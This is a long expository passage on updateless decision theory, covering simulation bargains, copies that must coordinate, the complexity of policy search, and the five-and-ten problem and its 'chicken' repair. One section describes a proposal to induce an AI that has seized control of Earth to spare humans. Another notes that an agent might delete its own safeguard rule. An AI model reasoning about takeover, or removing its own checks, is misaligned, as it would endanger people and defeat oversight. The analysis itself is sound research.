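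Armstrong uses self-confirming linkings for agents that aren't identical. A linking is a belief about how two agents' decisions are related. It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents hold it. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so their belief is true. But if they believe they will choose differently, both defect, so their belief is false. Armstrong's agents adopt a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. When several linkings are available and favour different agents, the agents need a way to agree on one. Armstrong leaves open how they would do this.

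### When simulators offer something real

The simulators in the war story control only what the forecaster sees. If they instead offered it something outside the simulation that it values, even a UDT agent may have reason to do what they want. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, another 2024 essay, Matolcsi argues that people could use such an offer to protect themselves from an AI that takes over the world.

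He supposes that humanity might build a superintelligence that shares its goals, and then settle much of the universe. Humanity could then simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI. If an AI takes over one of these societies but leaves its people alive and free, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer to run on. An AI that really has taken over Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare the people on Earth.

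Let s be the prior probability that humanity succeeds, and suppose that it would then run N simulations. Otherwise the AI takes over, and sparing people costs it one planet. If it values planets equally, the expected gain from a policy of sparing people is

s × N × 10 − (1 − s) × 1

With one simulation, sparing people is the better policy if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. With 1,000 simulations, s only has to be above about 0.01%. A CDT agent with thirder beliefs makes the same comparison while it is unsure whether it is simulated, but the offer will stop affecting its choice once it has seen enough of the universe to be confident that it is real. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to change its own code early on so that it can never harm people later, and has the simulators check the change before they reward it. A UDT agent would keep the bargain even if it knew it was real, just as it pays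 after losing a coin toss, but only if the simulators could check what it would do in that situation.

Matolcsi quotes several objections from Nate Soares, who argued in an earlier essay that decision theory will not save humanity. Soares thinks humanity's failure may already be close to certain. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, s is 2⁻⁷⁵, and by the formula above the successful humans would have to hand over about 4 × 10²² planets. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider every civilisation roughly like ours, including versions of humanity that took a different course 200 years ago. He thinks their chances are much better.

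Soares also objects that people who survive in one history can't know what an AI in another history would want. This is a problem for a trade between agents that never meet, but Matolcsi's simulators can observe the AI before they reward it. Another objection is that the survivors may prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi accepts that anyone who wants the most total good should reject the bargain, because it gives up several planets to save one. He would keep the bargain anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and he published the essay partly to give a future AI evidence that some people intend to keep it.

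Sparing people might also require the AI to give up more than a planet if it delays its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in a hundred million of the resources it could reach, and thinks the simulators could compensate it for that too. He is less sure that the AI would take simulations seriously, or that it would avoid killing billions of people during the takeover if killing them improved its chance of winning. So the formula gives some AIs a reason to leave survivors alone, but it is weak protection for people whose deaths would help an AI take over.

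### Turning questions of belief into questions of value

Critics complain that UDT replaces the question "Am I in a simulation?" with the question of how much to care about what happens in simulations. Dai himself has described UDT as converting such problems into ethical ones. One reader told him that he doesn't care about worlds his observations have ruled out, so he might as well update. Dai answered that someone who expects to face bets like counterfactual mugging would want his future self to care about those worlds. This gives the reader a reason to change his future values, but no reason to think his present ones are mistaken.

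Matolcsi embraces the change. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he declines to give a probability for being in a simulation and asks what decision depends on it. He offers Sleeping Beauty a choice at each waking between a piece of chocolate if the coin fell heads and a piece of chocolate with probability p. If two pieces that she will forget are twice as good as one, she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she wants only to maximise her chance of getting at least one, and is indifferent when

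1/2 × p + 1/2 × [1 − (1 − p)²] = 1/2

which gives p = 0.382. So the probability of heads that her choices seem to reveal depends on what she thinks a repeated pleasure is worth.

He applies the same reasoning to his own life. In his essay on the forecaster, he says there is a decent chance that he is in a brief simulation whose makers will thank him with a message in the sky. But he would not bet $100 on seeing the message, because money is worthless to him if the simulation is about to end. He mostly acts as if he were in the real world, where his choices could affect a vast future.

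*How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* uses the same possibility to argue for giving more weight to short-term good deeds. If 1,000 simulated copies of a person and one real one all help a neighbour, and simulated neighbours matter as much as real ones, the good deed happens 1,001 times. Only the real copy can affect the distant future, so an act aimed at that future has to do more than 1,001 times as much good as helping one neighbour to be the better policy. Someone who agreed on every fact about the simulations but gave simulated neighbours no weight would count only the real deed, and so could act differently.

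The change from belief to value helps someone designing a forecaster, because it is easier to decide whose interests the forecaster should serve than to find out how many strangers are simulating it. The designer still has to choose its prior over possible worlds, which is a separate dispute. The change is less helpful to a selfish person who wants to know what will happen to her next. Matolcsi admits he has no good answer for her and suggests that she reconsider whether she wants to be selfish. Someone who is merely curious whether her world is a simulation gets no answer from UDT, because she has no decision to make.

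## Two copies that must answer differently, and the cost of searching every policy

All 1,001 copies of the forecasting AI received the same question, so UDT could choose one answer for all of them. In February 2010 Dai noticed that his theory could fail when copies can tell themselves apart and need to answer differently. Suppose a predictor copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must then choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. The agent cares about the copies' total, which is either $20 or $0.

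People solve this easily by thinking of a convention, such as A for number 1 and B for number 2, and some of Dai's readers couldn't see the difficulty. Dai answered that he was asking about the design of an algorithm. He wanted to know whether it could find the right answer just by working out what its own output implies about its other instances' outputs.

On input 1, UDT1.0 has to decide what S(1) = A implies about S(2). If it assumes that the copies always choose alike, A and B both lead to $0. If it assumes that they always choose differently, A and B both lead to $20, so it might as well return A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing. If each copy breaks the tie by tossing a coin, they choose differently only half the time and average $10.

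UDT1.1 sets the number aside and compares whole policies:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |

Two policies tie for best, but both copies search the same list in the same order, so they choose the same policy. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B.

One of Dai's readers pointed out that UDT1.0 can also succeed, given a suitable mathematical intuition. For instance, the agent might assume on input 1 that S(2) is B whatever it does, and on input 2 that S(1) is A whatever it does. Each copy then chooses correctly, and both assumptions turn out to be true. Another reader called this cheating, because the designer has picked the answer in advance and presented it as intuition. The example does show that UDT1.0 need not fail, but the designer has to solve the coordination problem first, whereas UDT1.1 solves it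 by itself.

Dai suspected that TDT had the same fault, though he wasn't sure he understood TDT well enough to say. Some people had hoped that agents with different code and aims could reach a fair outcome by considering how their choices are correlated. Dai thought that if this isn't enough for an agent and its copy, it may never be enough for agents that differ, and he suggested that they might have to agree explicitly on how to merge their preferences.

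### Settling for $10

An agent that chooses one output at a time can also fail when its answers need to match. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent using UDT1.1 always chooses $20, but one using UDT1.0 may choose $10, depending on its prior.

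Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent gives a probability q to its saying $20 after tails. If it treats that answer as independent of the one it is about to give, its prior expected payoffs are

Say $20: 20q

Say $10: 10(1 − q)

The agent says $20 only if q is above 1/3. If q is 0.2, it expects $4 from saying $20 and $8 from saying $10, so it says $10. It would also say $10 after tails, so it was right to doubt that it would say $20.

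Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The players here are the agent after heads and the agent after tails, and they even have the same goal. Saying $10 both times is one equilibrium, and saying $20 both times is another. The card player who always shows its card is stuck in the same way, since it gains nothing by changing what it does with only one card.

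An agent that assumed its two answers always match would say $20. In Dai's problem, the same assumption costs it the whole $20. UDT1.1 needs no assumption about how its answers are related, because each policy on its list specifies them all.

### Choosing a rule and ignoring the observation

Unlike CDT and EDT, UDT1.1 chooses a whole rule instead of an act, and it doesn't condition on what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two differences by drawing causal graphs with one node for the agent's decision and another for the rule behind it. An updating agent sets the decision node and conditions on the observation, while an updateless agent sets the rule node without conditioning on it.

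An agent that chooses a policy instead of an act can still update on what it has seen. After losing the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, it could compare the policy of paying with the policy of refusing while conditioning on heads, and it would refuse, just as it would if it were choosing an act. MacDermott and colleagues therefore prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection". They hold that an agent must both choose a policy and evaluate it without updating if it is to act as it would have committed itself to act.

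Dai's two versions of UDT allow a finer comparison. UDT1.0 makes only the second change, and it pays after heads. In the problem with two copies, the first change does all the work. An agent that conditions on being number 1 loses nothing, because learning its number doesn't rule out the existence of number 2. If every agent below assumes that its copies and predictors follow the same rule as it does, the results are:

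| | After a lost toss | Two copies that must differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses one output, updates | Refuses | Can fail |
| Chooses a whole rule, updates | Refuses | Succeeds |
| Chooses one output, doesn't update (UDT1.0) | Pays | Can fail |
| Chooses a whole rule, doesn't update (UDT1.1) | Pays | Succeeds |

MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule changes what an updating agent does, but they consider only problems with a single decision, and Dai's has two. For simplicity, they also treat FDT as choosing a whole rule. The published version of FDT handles observations as UDT1.0 does, so it can fail with the two copies in the same way.

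Neither change makes an agent take its copies into account. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless CDT that takes one box when both boxes are transparent but still defects against its twin. They think an updateless EDT could probably replace FDT, since the two disagree only on problems that philosophers consider poorly defined.

### Counting the policies

A predictor in these problems has to respond to the agent's rule. MacDermott and colleagues use the transparent boxes to explain why. Suppose the predictor must fill the second box exactly when the agent will take one box. An agent that takes one box only when the second is empty would make every forecast wrong. The contradiction disappears if the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because that is a fact about the agent's rule. In general, what happens next can depend on what the agent would do in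 every situation.

UDT1.1 then has to compare a huge number of policies. Imagine an agent that has two possible actions and receives one of two observations after each action. A policy gives it an action for every sequence of observations it might have seen so far. If it acts five times, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such sequences, and so 2³¹ policies, or about 2 billion. If it acts ten times, there are 1,023 sequences and 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. A computer that could evaluate a billion policies per second would need:

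| Steps | Sequences | Policies | Time to evaluate them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | Under a microsecond |
| 5 | 31 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 290 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9.0 × 10³⁰⁷ | 3 × 10²⁹¹ years |

With *a* actions and *o* observations, the number of policies after *n* steps is roughly *a*^(*o*^*n*). This growth is doubly exponential because the exponent, *o*^*n*, grows exponentially.

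An agent can avoid most of this work by using backward induction if its environment responds only to what it has actually done. It first finds the best final action for every possible past, then uses the values of those actions to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start. Each past includes the agent's own actions, so it must consider 341 pasts over five steps and 349,525 over ten. Backward induction fails when a predictor is involved, because the value of an action may then depend on what the agent would have done in another situation.

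No other shortcut works for every environment. For any policy, one can describe an environment that gives a reward of 1 to an agent that follows exactly that policy and 0 to all others. Finding the policy is then like opening a lock with 31 switches. Each failed attempt rules out only one setting, so an agent that can only try policies will need about a billion attempts on average. This argument only counts attempts, so it doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about computation.

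An agent with a complete description of the lock could read off the right setting. But a complete description of a general environment is enormous. It needs a probability for the next observation for each combination of a sequence and a policy. For five steps, that is 31 × 2³¹, or about 67 billion, numbers. In practice an agent would have to learn those numbers or have a designer supply them. UDT1.1 assumes that they are already in the agent's prior.

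### What forgetting does to the search

Complexity theorists represent policy search more compactly, as a decision tree that lists every point at which the agent or chance acts, and measure how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the tree. A predictor that runs the agent adds another point at which the agent acts, in the same information set as its real choice. The savings agent's simulated and real runs, for example, are two points in one information set.

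Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that if the agent has perfect recall, an algorithm can find an ex ante optimal strategy in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the tree's size. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, and NP-hardness doesn't imply that the search must take exponential time.

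Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the problem stays hard even for very simple trees. It is hard in trees three moves deep with only one information set. It is also hard in trees four moves deep with two actions at each choice, even if the agent never passes through the same information set twice. Dai's problem is a small example of this second kind of forgetting, since copy 2 acts without knowing what copy 1 chose.

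Approximating the best value is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that no algorithm can approximate it to arbitrary precision in time polynomial in both the size of the tree and the precision required, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP without error in expected polynomial time. Even for a fixed margin of error ε below 1/8, it is NP-complete to tell a tree in which some strategy is worth at least v from one in which every strategy is worth at most v − ε.

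### Policies as polynomials

These results follow from a close connection between forgetful agents and polynomials. The probability of reaching a particular outcome is a product of the probabilities of the moves that lead to it. Expected utility adds up these products, each multiplied by the utility of its outcome, so it is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities. The absentminded driver's was 4p − 3p². If Dai's copies choose A with probabilities x and y, their expected total is

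20x(1 − y) + 20(1 − x)y = 20x + 20y − 40xy

The last term makes the problem difficult for UDT1.0. Without it, each copy could maximise its own part of the sum and ignore the other copy.

The connection also runs the other way, because one can turn any polynomial into a decision problem. To maximise 2x²y − 3xyz with each variable between 0 and 1, let a fair coin choose between the two terms. If it chooses the first, the agent faces the x question twice and the y question once, and gets 4 if it answers "left" every time. If it chooses the second, the agent faces the x, y and z questions once each, and loses 6 if it answers "left" every time. All other outcomes pay nothing. The agent can't tell one appearance of a question from another, so it uses the same probability at each. Its expected utility is

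1/2 × 4x²y − 1/2 × 6xyz = 2x²y − 3xyz

A fast method for finding the best policy would therefore also maximise polynomials quickly, and mathematicians already knew that problem to be NP-hard.

Finding an exact answer is even harder, because the best probability may be irrational. If the driver has a third junction, and the second and third exits are worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0, his expected payoff is p − p³, which is highest at p = 1/√3. Deciding whether any strategy reaches an exact target value is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

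Policies that meet a weaker standard than optimality are much easier to find. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the best policy, called the ex ante optimum, with two kinds of equilibrium. At a CDT equilibrium, the agent can't gain by changing its action on a single occasion, and at an EDT equilibrium it can't gain by changing what it does throughout one information set. Finding the optimum is NP-hard even at moderate precision. At that precision, algorithms can find approximate equilibria of both kinds in polynomial time, though for EDT equilibria the number of actions at each choice must stay fixed. That restriction matters because in a tree with only one information set, an EDT equilibrium is the best policy.

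When there is a second player, the agent can be left with no stable policy. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty taker who chooses a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. If she always picks one side, the goalkeeper learns to cover it. If she picks at random both times, her choices often fail to match, and she would do better to always pick the same side. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, and deciding whether a game of this kind has one is harder than any problem in NP, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

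### What computers can solve

Problems that are hard in theory are sometimes manageable in practice. The 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues tests this on 61 decision problems, with trees ranging from 86 points to about 23 million. Some are versions of the simulate-then-deploy game, with several kinds of test and several rounds of real use. In others, the agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone it has found unsuitable, like a Battleship player who forgets every miss. The rest are random trees.

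Tewolde and colleagues gave the problems to Gurobi, a commercial program that searches until it can guarantee the best answer. It finished only on small trees, with up to about 100,000 points for the simulation problems and 20,000 for the others. They also ran several methods that start from a random policy and improve it step by step. Gradient descent adjusts every probability slightly in the direction that raises expected utility. AMSGrad does the same but adapts the size of its steps. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better the agent would have done with that action than with its current mixture. It then plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. A variant, RM+, resets negative totals to zero.

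| Method | Problems finished, of 61 | Problems with the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
| AMSGrad | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| RM+ | 55 | 43 |

Most runs had a four-hour limit, and a tie for the best value counts for every tied method. AMSGrad finished most often, but Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings of it on each problem and kept the best, while regret matching has no settings to adjust. On a simulation problem with 4 million points, RM+ took 7 minutes to reach the same value that gradient descent reached in 45. So an agent can now find a reasonable policy for a test-and-deploy problem far too large to solve by hand.

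For every method except Gurobi, "finished" means the method has reached a policy whose expected utility no small change would raise, to first order. This is called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, and in these problems it is the same as a CDT equilibrium. It may not be the best policy, or even close to it.

Dai's copies show how weak the guarantee is. If both toss a coin, neither can gain by changing its own probability, because the slope of the total in x is 20 − 40y, which is zero at y = 1/2. Coin tossing is therefore a KKT point, but it is worth $10, while the best policy is worth $20. If the copies start with equal probabilities and both follow the gradient, their probabilities stay equal and they end up tossing coins. If their starting probabilities differ even slightly, the difference grows until one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. A random starting point therefore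 makes the copies choose differently, as the list does in UDT1.1.

Randomness doesn't always help. Suppose the driver gets 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for passing both junctions. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his expected payoff is 1 − p + 2p², so he should always continue and get 2. But the payoff falls as p rises from 0 to 1/4, so a gradient method that starts below 1/4 will lead him to exit at once and get 1.

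Tewolde and colleagues construct much worse cases. One uses the polynomial (x²⁰ − 0.1)² ÷ 0.1, where x is a single probability. It equals 8.1 at x = 1 but only 0.1 at x = 0, and a method that starts at a random x has an 89% chance of moving toward x = 0. Regret matching fails in other cases because its first step is so large. On 16x²(1 − x)², which is highest at x = 1/2, it jumps from 0.4 to 1, where the value and slope are both zero, and stays there.

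The benchmark problems were easier than this. In most cases where Gurobi found the true optimum, the faster methods found it too, though on one random tree of about 7,000 points none of them got above 0.50, when the optimum was 0.53. For larger trees nobody knows the optimum, so the methods can only be compared with each other.

### Restricting the environment

Another way to make the search manageable is to rule out environments like the lock. A proposal from 2024 considers "locally affine" environments, in which each of the agent's choices makes its own separate contribution to the probability of any given observation. In symbols, with two actions at each choice,

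P(next observation) = c + m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of taking the second action in each situation, and c and the m's are constants. One set of constants belongs to each sequence of observations. For five steps, that makes 31 × 32 = 992 numbers instead of 67 billion.

Each m measures how strongly a choice in one situation influences what happens in another. In the hitchhiker problem, a policy of paying raises the chance of a lift from 1% to 99%, so the later choice's influence on the driver's earlier one is 0.98. This gives a rule of thumb that an agent should act for the sake of an earlier forecast if its choice influences that forecast by more than the probability of the situation it is in, because the forecast is then likely to matter more. The rule is only a rough guide because it ignores how much money is at stake in each situation.

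The lock can't belong to this class. A probability must stay between 0 and 1 under every policy, so the sizes of the influences on any one observation can add up to at most 1. If all 31 choices matter equally, each can change the probability by at most 1/31. An environment in this class can therefore give a reward more often as the agent follows more of its instructions, but it can't withhold the reward entirely because of a single mistake.

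Even so, choosing one output at a time can fail here. Suppose an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The probability of each observation fits the formula above, but the expected utility does not:

(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. An agent does better to fight if it expects to fight less often than that, and to take the safe option if it expects to fight more often.

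The proposal turns this into a method. The agent forecasts its own policy, works out which action it should take slightly more often, and takes that action. With the monster, it fights whenever it puts its chance of fighting below 1/4. If its forecasts are accurate over many such choices, they should hover around 1/4, and it will fight about a quarter of the time. This takes far less work than comparing every policy, but it leads only to a local optimum. It also requires the agent to forecast its own output reliably, and the mathematics for that is unfinished. The hope is that an agent with many choices to adjust will seldom get stuck at a bad local optimum. This is often true when engineers train neural networks, but nobody has proved it for policies.

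### Agents that plan for the worst case

A few researchers have built agents that search over policies on a small scale. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. It values each policy by its expected reward under whichever hypothesis in the set is worst for that policy, and picks the policy with the highest value.

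The theory also changes how the agent updates. Before deleting the possibilities that an observation rules out, the agent adds their expected value to a running total for each hypothesis. This keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. When the agent has just one precise hypothesis, the rule reduces to ordinary updating, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their agent then behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

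Their agent works from a list of candidate policies. They tested it on a small Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, its expected reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

The expected payoff rises with p, the probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55, and falls with p when α is below 0.55. The agent took one box in the first case and two in the second. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $9 and two-boxing $2.

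The agent had nothing to learn, because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and the environment received its policy directly. It also had nothing to observe before choosing, so the test can't show whether it would pay after a lost coin toss. The list of candidates was manageable because a single probability, p, describes the whole policy. Covering p in steps of 0.01 would take 101 entries. For an agent with 31 separate choices, the same grid would take 101³¹ entries, or about 10⁶², so a coarse grid doesn't stop the number of policies from growing exponentially with the number of choices.

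Aryal and colleagues also tested how much an agent loses by planning for the worst case. The agent repeatedly chose between two options, and in risky worlds the option that usually scored higher occasionally caused a catastrophic loss of 1,000 points. When 99% of worlds were risky, Bayesian agents that had assumed only 1% were risky met a catastrophe about 65% of the time, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior that always took the option it rated best did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 points short of the best possible total, while a Bayesian agent that knew the true odds fell short by 0.4.

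## When the agent must reason about its own output: the five-and-ten problem and the digit of pi

A UDT agent can rank its policies only if it knows what would happen under each one, and *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves that job to its "mathematical intuition subroutine".

Reasoning about its own output is hard for an agent because its code and input already determine that output. If an agent's code makes it take one box, the statement "this code returns 'both boxes'" is false in the same way that "7 × 8 = 54" is false. The agent still has to work out what would follow if the statement were true. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output.

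The usual tools for "what if" questions fail here. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) ÷ P(A), and *Embedded Agency* points out that this becomes 0 ÷ 0 when the agent is certain that it won't do A. In standard logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so any conclusion follows from an output that the agent doesn't give.

### Choosing by proof

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, tried to replace intuition with proof. The agent in Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) can read its own code and the world's code. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

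if the agent does a, the payoff is u

and then does whichever a it has found with the largest u. In Newcomb's problem, the world's program calls the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to let the agent choose. From this alone, the agent can prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000, so it takes one box.

Since this agent never takes both boxes, "if the agent takes both boxes, the payoff is a billion dollars" counts as true. But an agent that found a proof of it would take both boxes and receive $1,000, so its axioms would have proved a false statement. If the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements, the agent can't find such a proof. An agent that is too optimistic about an option tries it, but one that is too pessimistic avoids it and may never find out that it was wrong.

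One of Slepnev's readers gave an example in which pessimism badly hurts an agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose the first action yields 1,000 and the second yields 5, but the agent's intuition module assigns 99% probability to the claim that if the agent takes the first action it gets 1, and if it takes the second it gets 5. The agent takes the second action and gets 5. Both parts of the claim are then true, the first because the agent didn't take the first action and the second because it took the second action and got 5. So a designer can't find a good intuition module just by rejecting those that assign high probability to false statements.

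### Why an agent might take the $5

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can fall into the same trap using nothing but valid proofs. The agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, it spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

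Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent then finds the proof, compares $5 with $0, and takes the $5.
3. This makes P true. The first half holds because the agent gets $5, and the second half holds because the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
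5. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. So P does have a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

The proof is valid, and P is true because the agent acts on the proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because there is no mistake for the agent to find.

The argument here relies mainly on Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem shows that a good set of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves. This is surprising, because one might expect the axioms to prove it for every P.

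The argument for it uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referential sentences. Suppose the system can prove L. It can then also prove that L is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P. We are assuming that the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", so P is true. We have now shown that if L is provable, then P. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

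*Embedded Agency* concedes that its example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $10 only by default. An agent that looked at short proofs first would quickly prove that the $10 bill is worth $10. But if somebody rewrote the world's program in a more complicated way with the same payoffs, proofs like that one would become longer. The spurious proof would stay about the same length, so the agent might find it first.

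According to *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), the trap requires the agent to know that if there is a proof that the $10 leads to $0, it will find that proof before any other proof about the $10. An agent that accepts proofs from others is also at risk. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that checks any proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give this agent a proof that is valid only because the agent will act on it.

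People don't make this mistake. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think that if she took the $5, she would have to be blind. This prediction is odd but harmless, because it counts against an option she should reject anyway.

### Adding uncertainty

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do keeps it from having to divide by zero, but *Embedded Agency* gives two reasons why this often fails to solve the problem. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. Second, the agent may be unsure for the wrong reason. Suppose it always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster because it would be broken. It may always go left for this reason, without having learned anything about the path on the right.

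Another approach is to force the agent to take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It then learns that taking the $10 leads to $10. This works if the agent faces similar choices many times, but it only teaches the agent what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or regards it as a fluke. The agent could conclude that stealing is worthwhile, although the interviewer would never hire a guard whose policy was to steal.

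### Playing chicken

Nesov suggested a different repair, which people in the field call playing chicken with the universe. If the agent proves that it won't do something, it does it. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built this rule into an agent with three steps:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that the axioms prove it leads to.
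3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent can prove that taking the $10 leads to $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to $0, it could combine the two results to prove that it won't take the $10. The first step would then make it take the $10, so the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms are sound, the agent never proves that taking the $10 leads to $0, and never has to use the first step.

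Slepnev's agent is sure to take the best action if its axioms are sound and prove a payoff for every action. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin. When the axioms don't prove a payoff for some action, the agent fails. Slepnev thought the method worked well for "fair" problems, but admitted he had no good account of games between players with different payoffs.

The agent also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given statement has a proof. Slepnev's earlier agent avoided this by searching only for proofs up to a maximum length, but the designer had to choose that length arbitrarily. Later versions in provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, need neither the oracle nor an explicit chicken rule, although they still do something very similar.

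Benson-Tilsen asks whether an agent could avoid the rule by searching for proofs in a better order. He considers agents that know their search order and stop at the first payoff they can prove for each action. He proves that the only order that always works starts with the best conceivable payoff for every action. If such an agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking it yields the best conceivable payoff. It would then take the $10, so this search order is another form of playing chicken.

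The rule is designed to prevent the agent from knowing what it will do, and Benson-Tilsen points out that an agent able to edit its own code might delete the rule. The agent also has to trust its axioms completely. If they contain a mistake that lets the agent prove it won't take some terrible action, the rule makes it take that action.

The rule also affects what the agent imagines. Suppose that the $5 bill is always worth $5, and that the $10 bill is worth $10 unless the axioms prove that the agent won't take it, in which case it is worth nothing. Somebody who just takes the $10 bill gets $10. But the chicken-playing agent can imagine taking it only by imagining that the first step made it do so, and in that case the bill is worthless, so the agent takes the $5. The rule gives the agent a logically possible way to take each action, but the circumstances in which it does so may change the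 payoff.

Others have tried to tell sensible counterfactuals from silly ones by the length of their proofs. Slepnev objected that somebody could change which proofs are longest by tampering with the formal system. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a case that needs no tampering. An agent chooses between an option worth 5 and an option worth 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second option only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that this option is worth 10.

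If the agent took the second option, Peano arithmetic would have proved its own consistency. By a theorem of Gödel's, it can do that only if it is inconsistent. So it is easy to prove that if the agent takes the second option, it gets 0. But almost all mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and anyone who just took the second option would get 10.

In a setting with probabilities, an agent could play chicken by taking any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may only make the probability infinitesimal. Meulemans and colleagues instead handle self-prediction with reflective oracles. A program might query the oracle about whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle can answer at random, such that the program prints 1 exactly half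 the time. This allows an agent to have consistent beliefs about itself.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules of reasoning. It shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent applies them to sentences about itself, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid Löb's theorem. An agent that uses one of these logics can reflect on its beliefs without contradiction, but it would still need an account of what would follow from an output it won't give.

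### A coin toss replaced by a digit of pi

The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows too much about itself, and an updateless agent can also know too much about mathematics. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin in his original problem with the 10,000th digit of pi. The agent loses $100 if the digit is even and wins $10,000 if it is odd, the same stakes as before.

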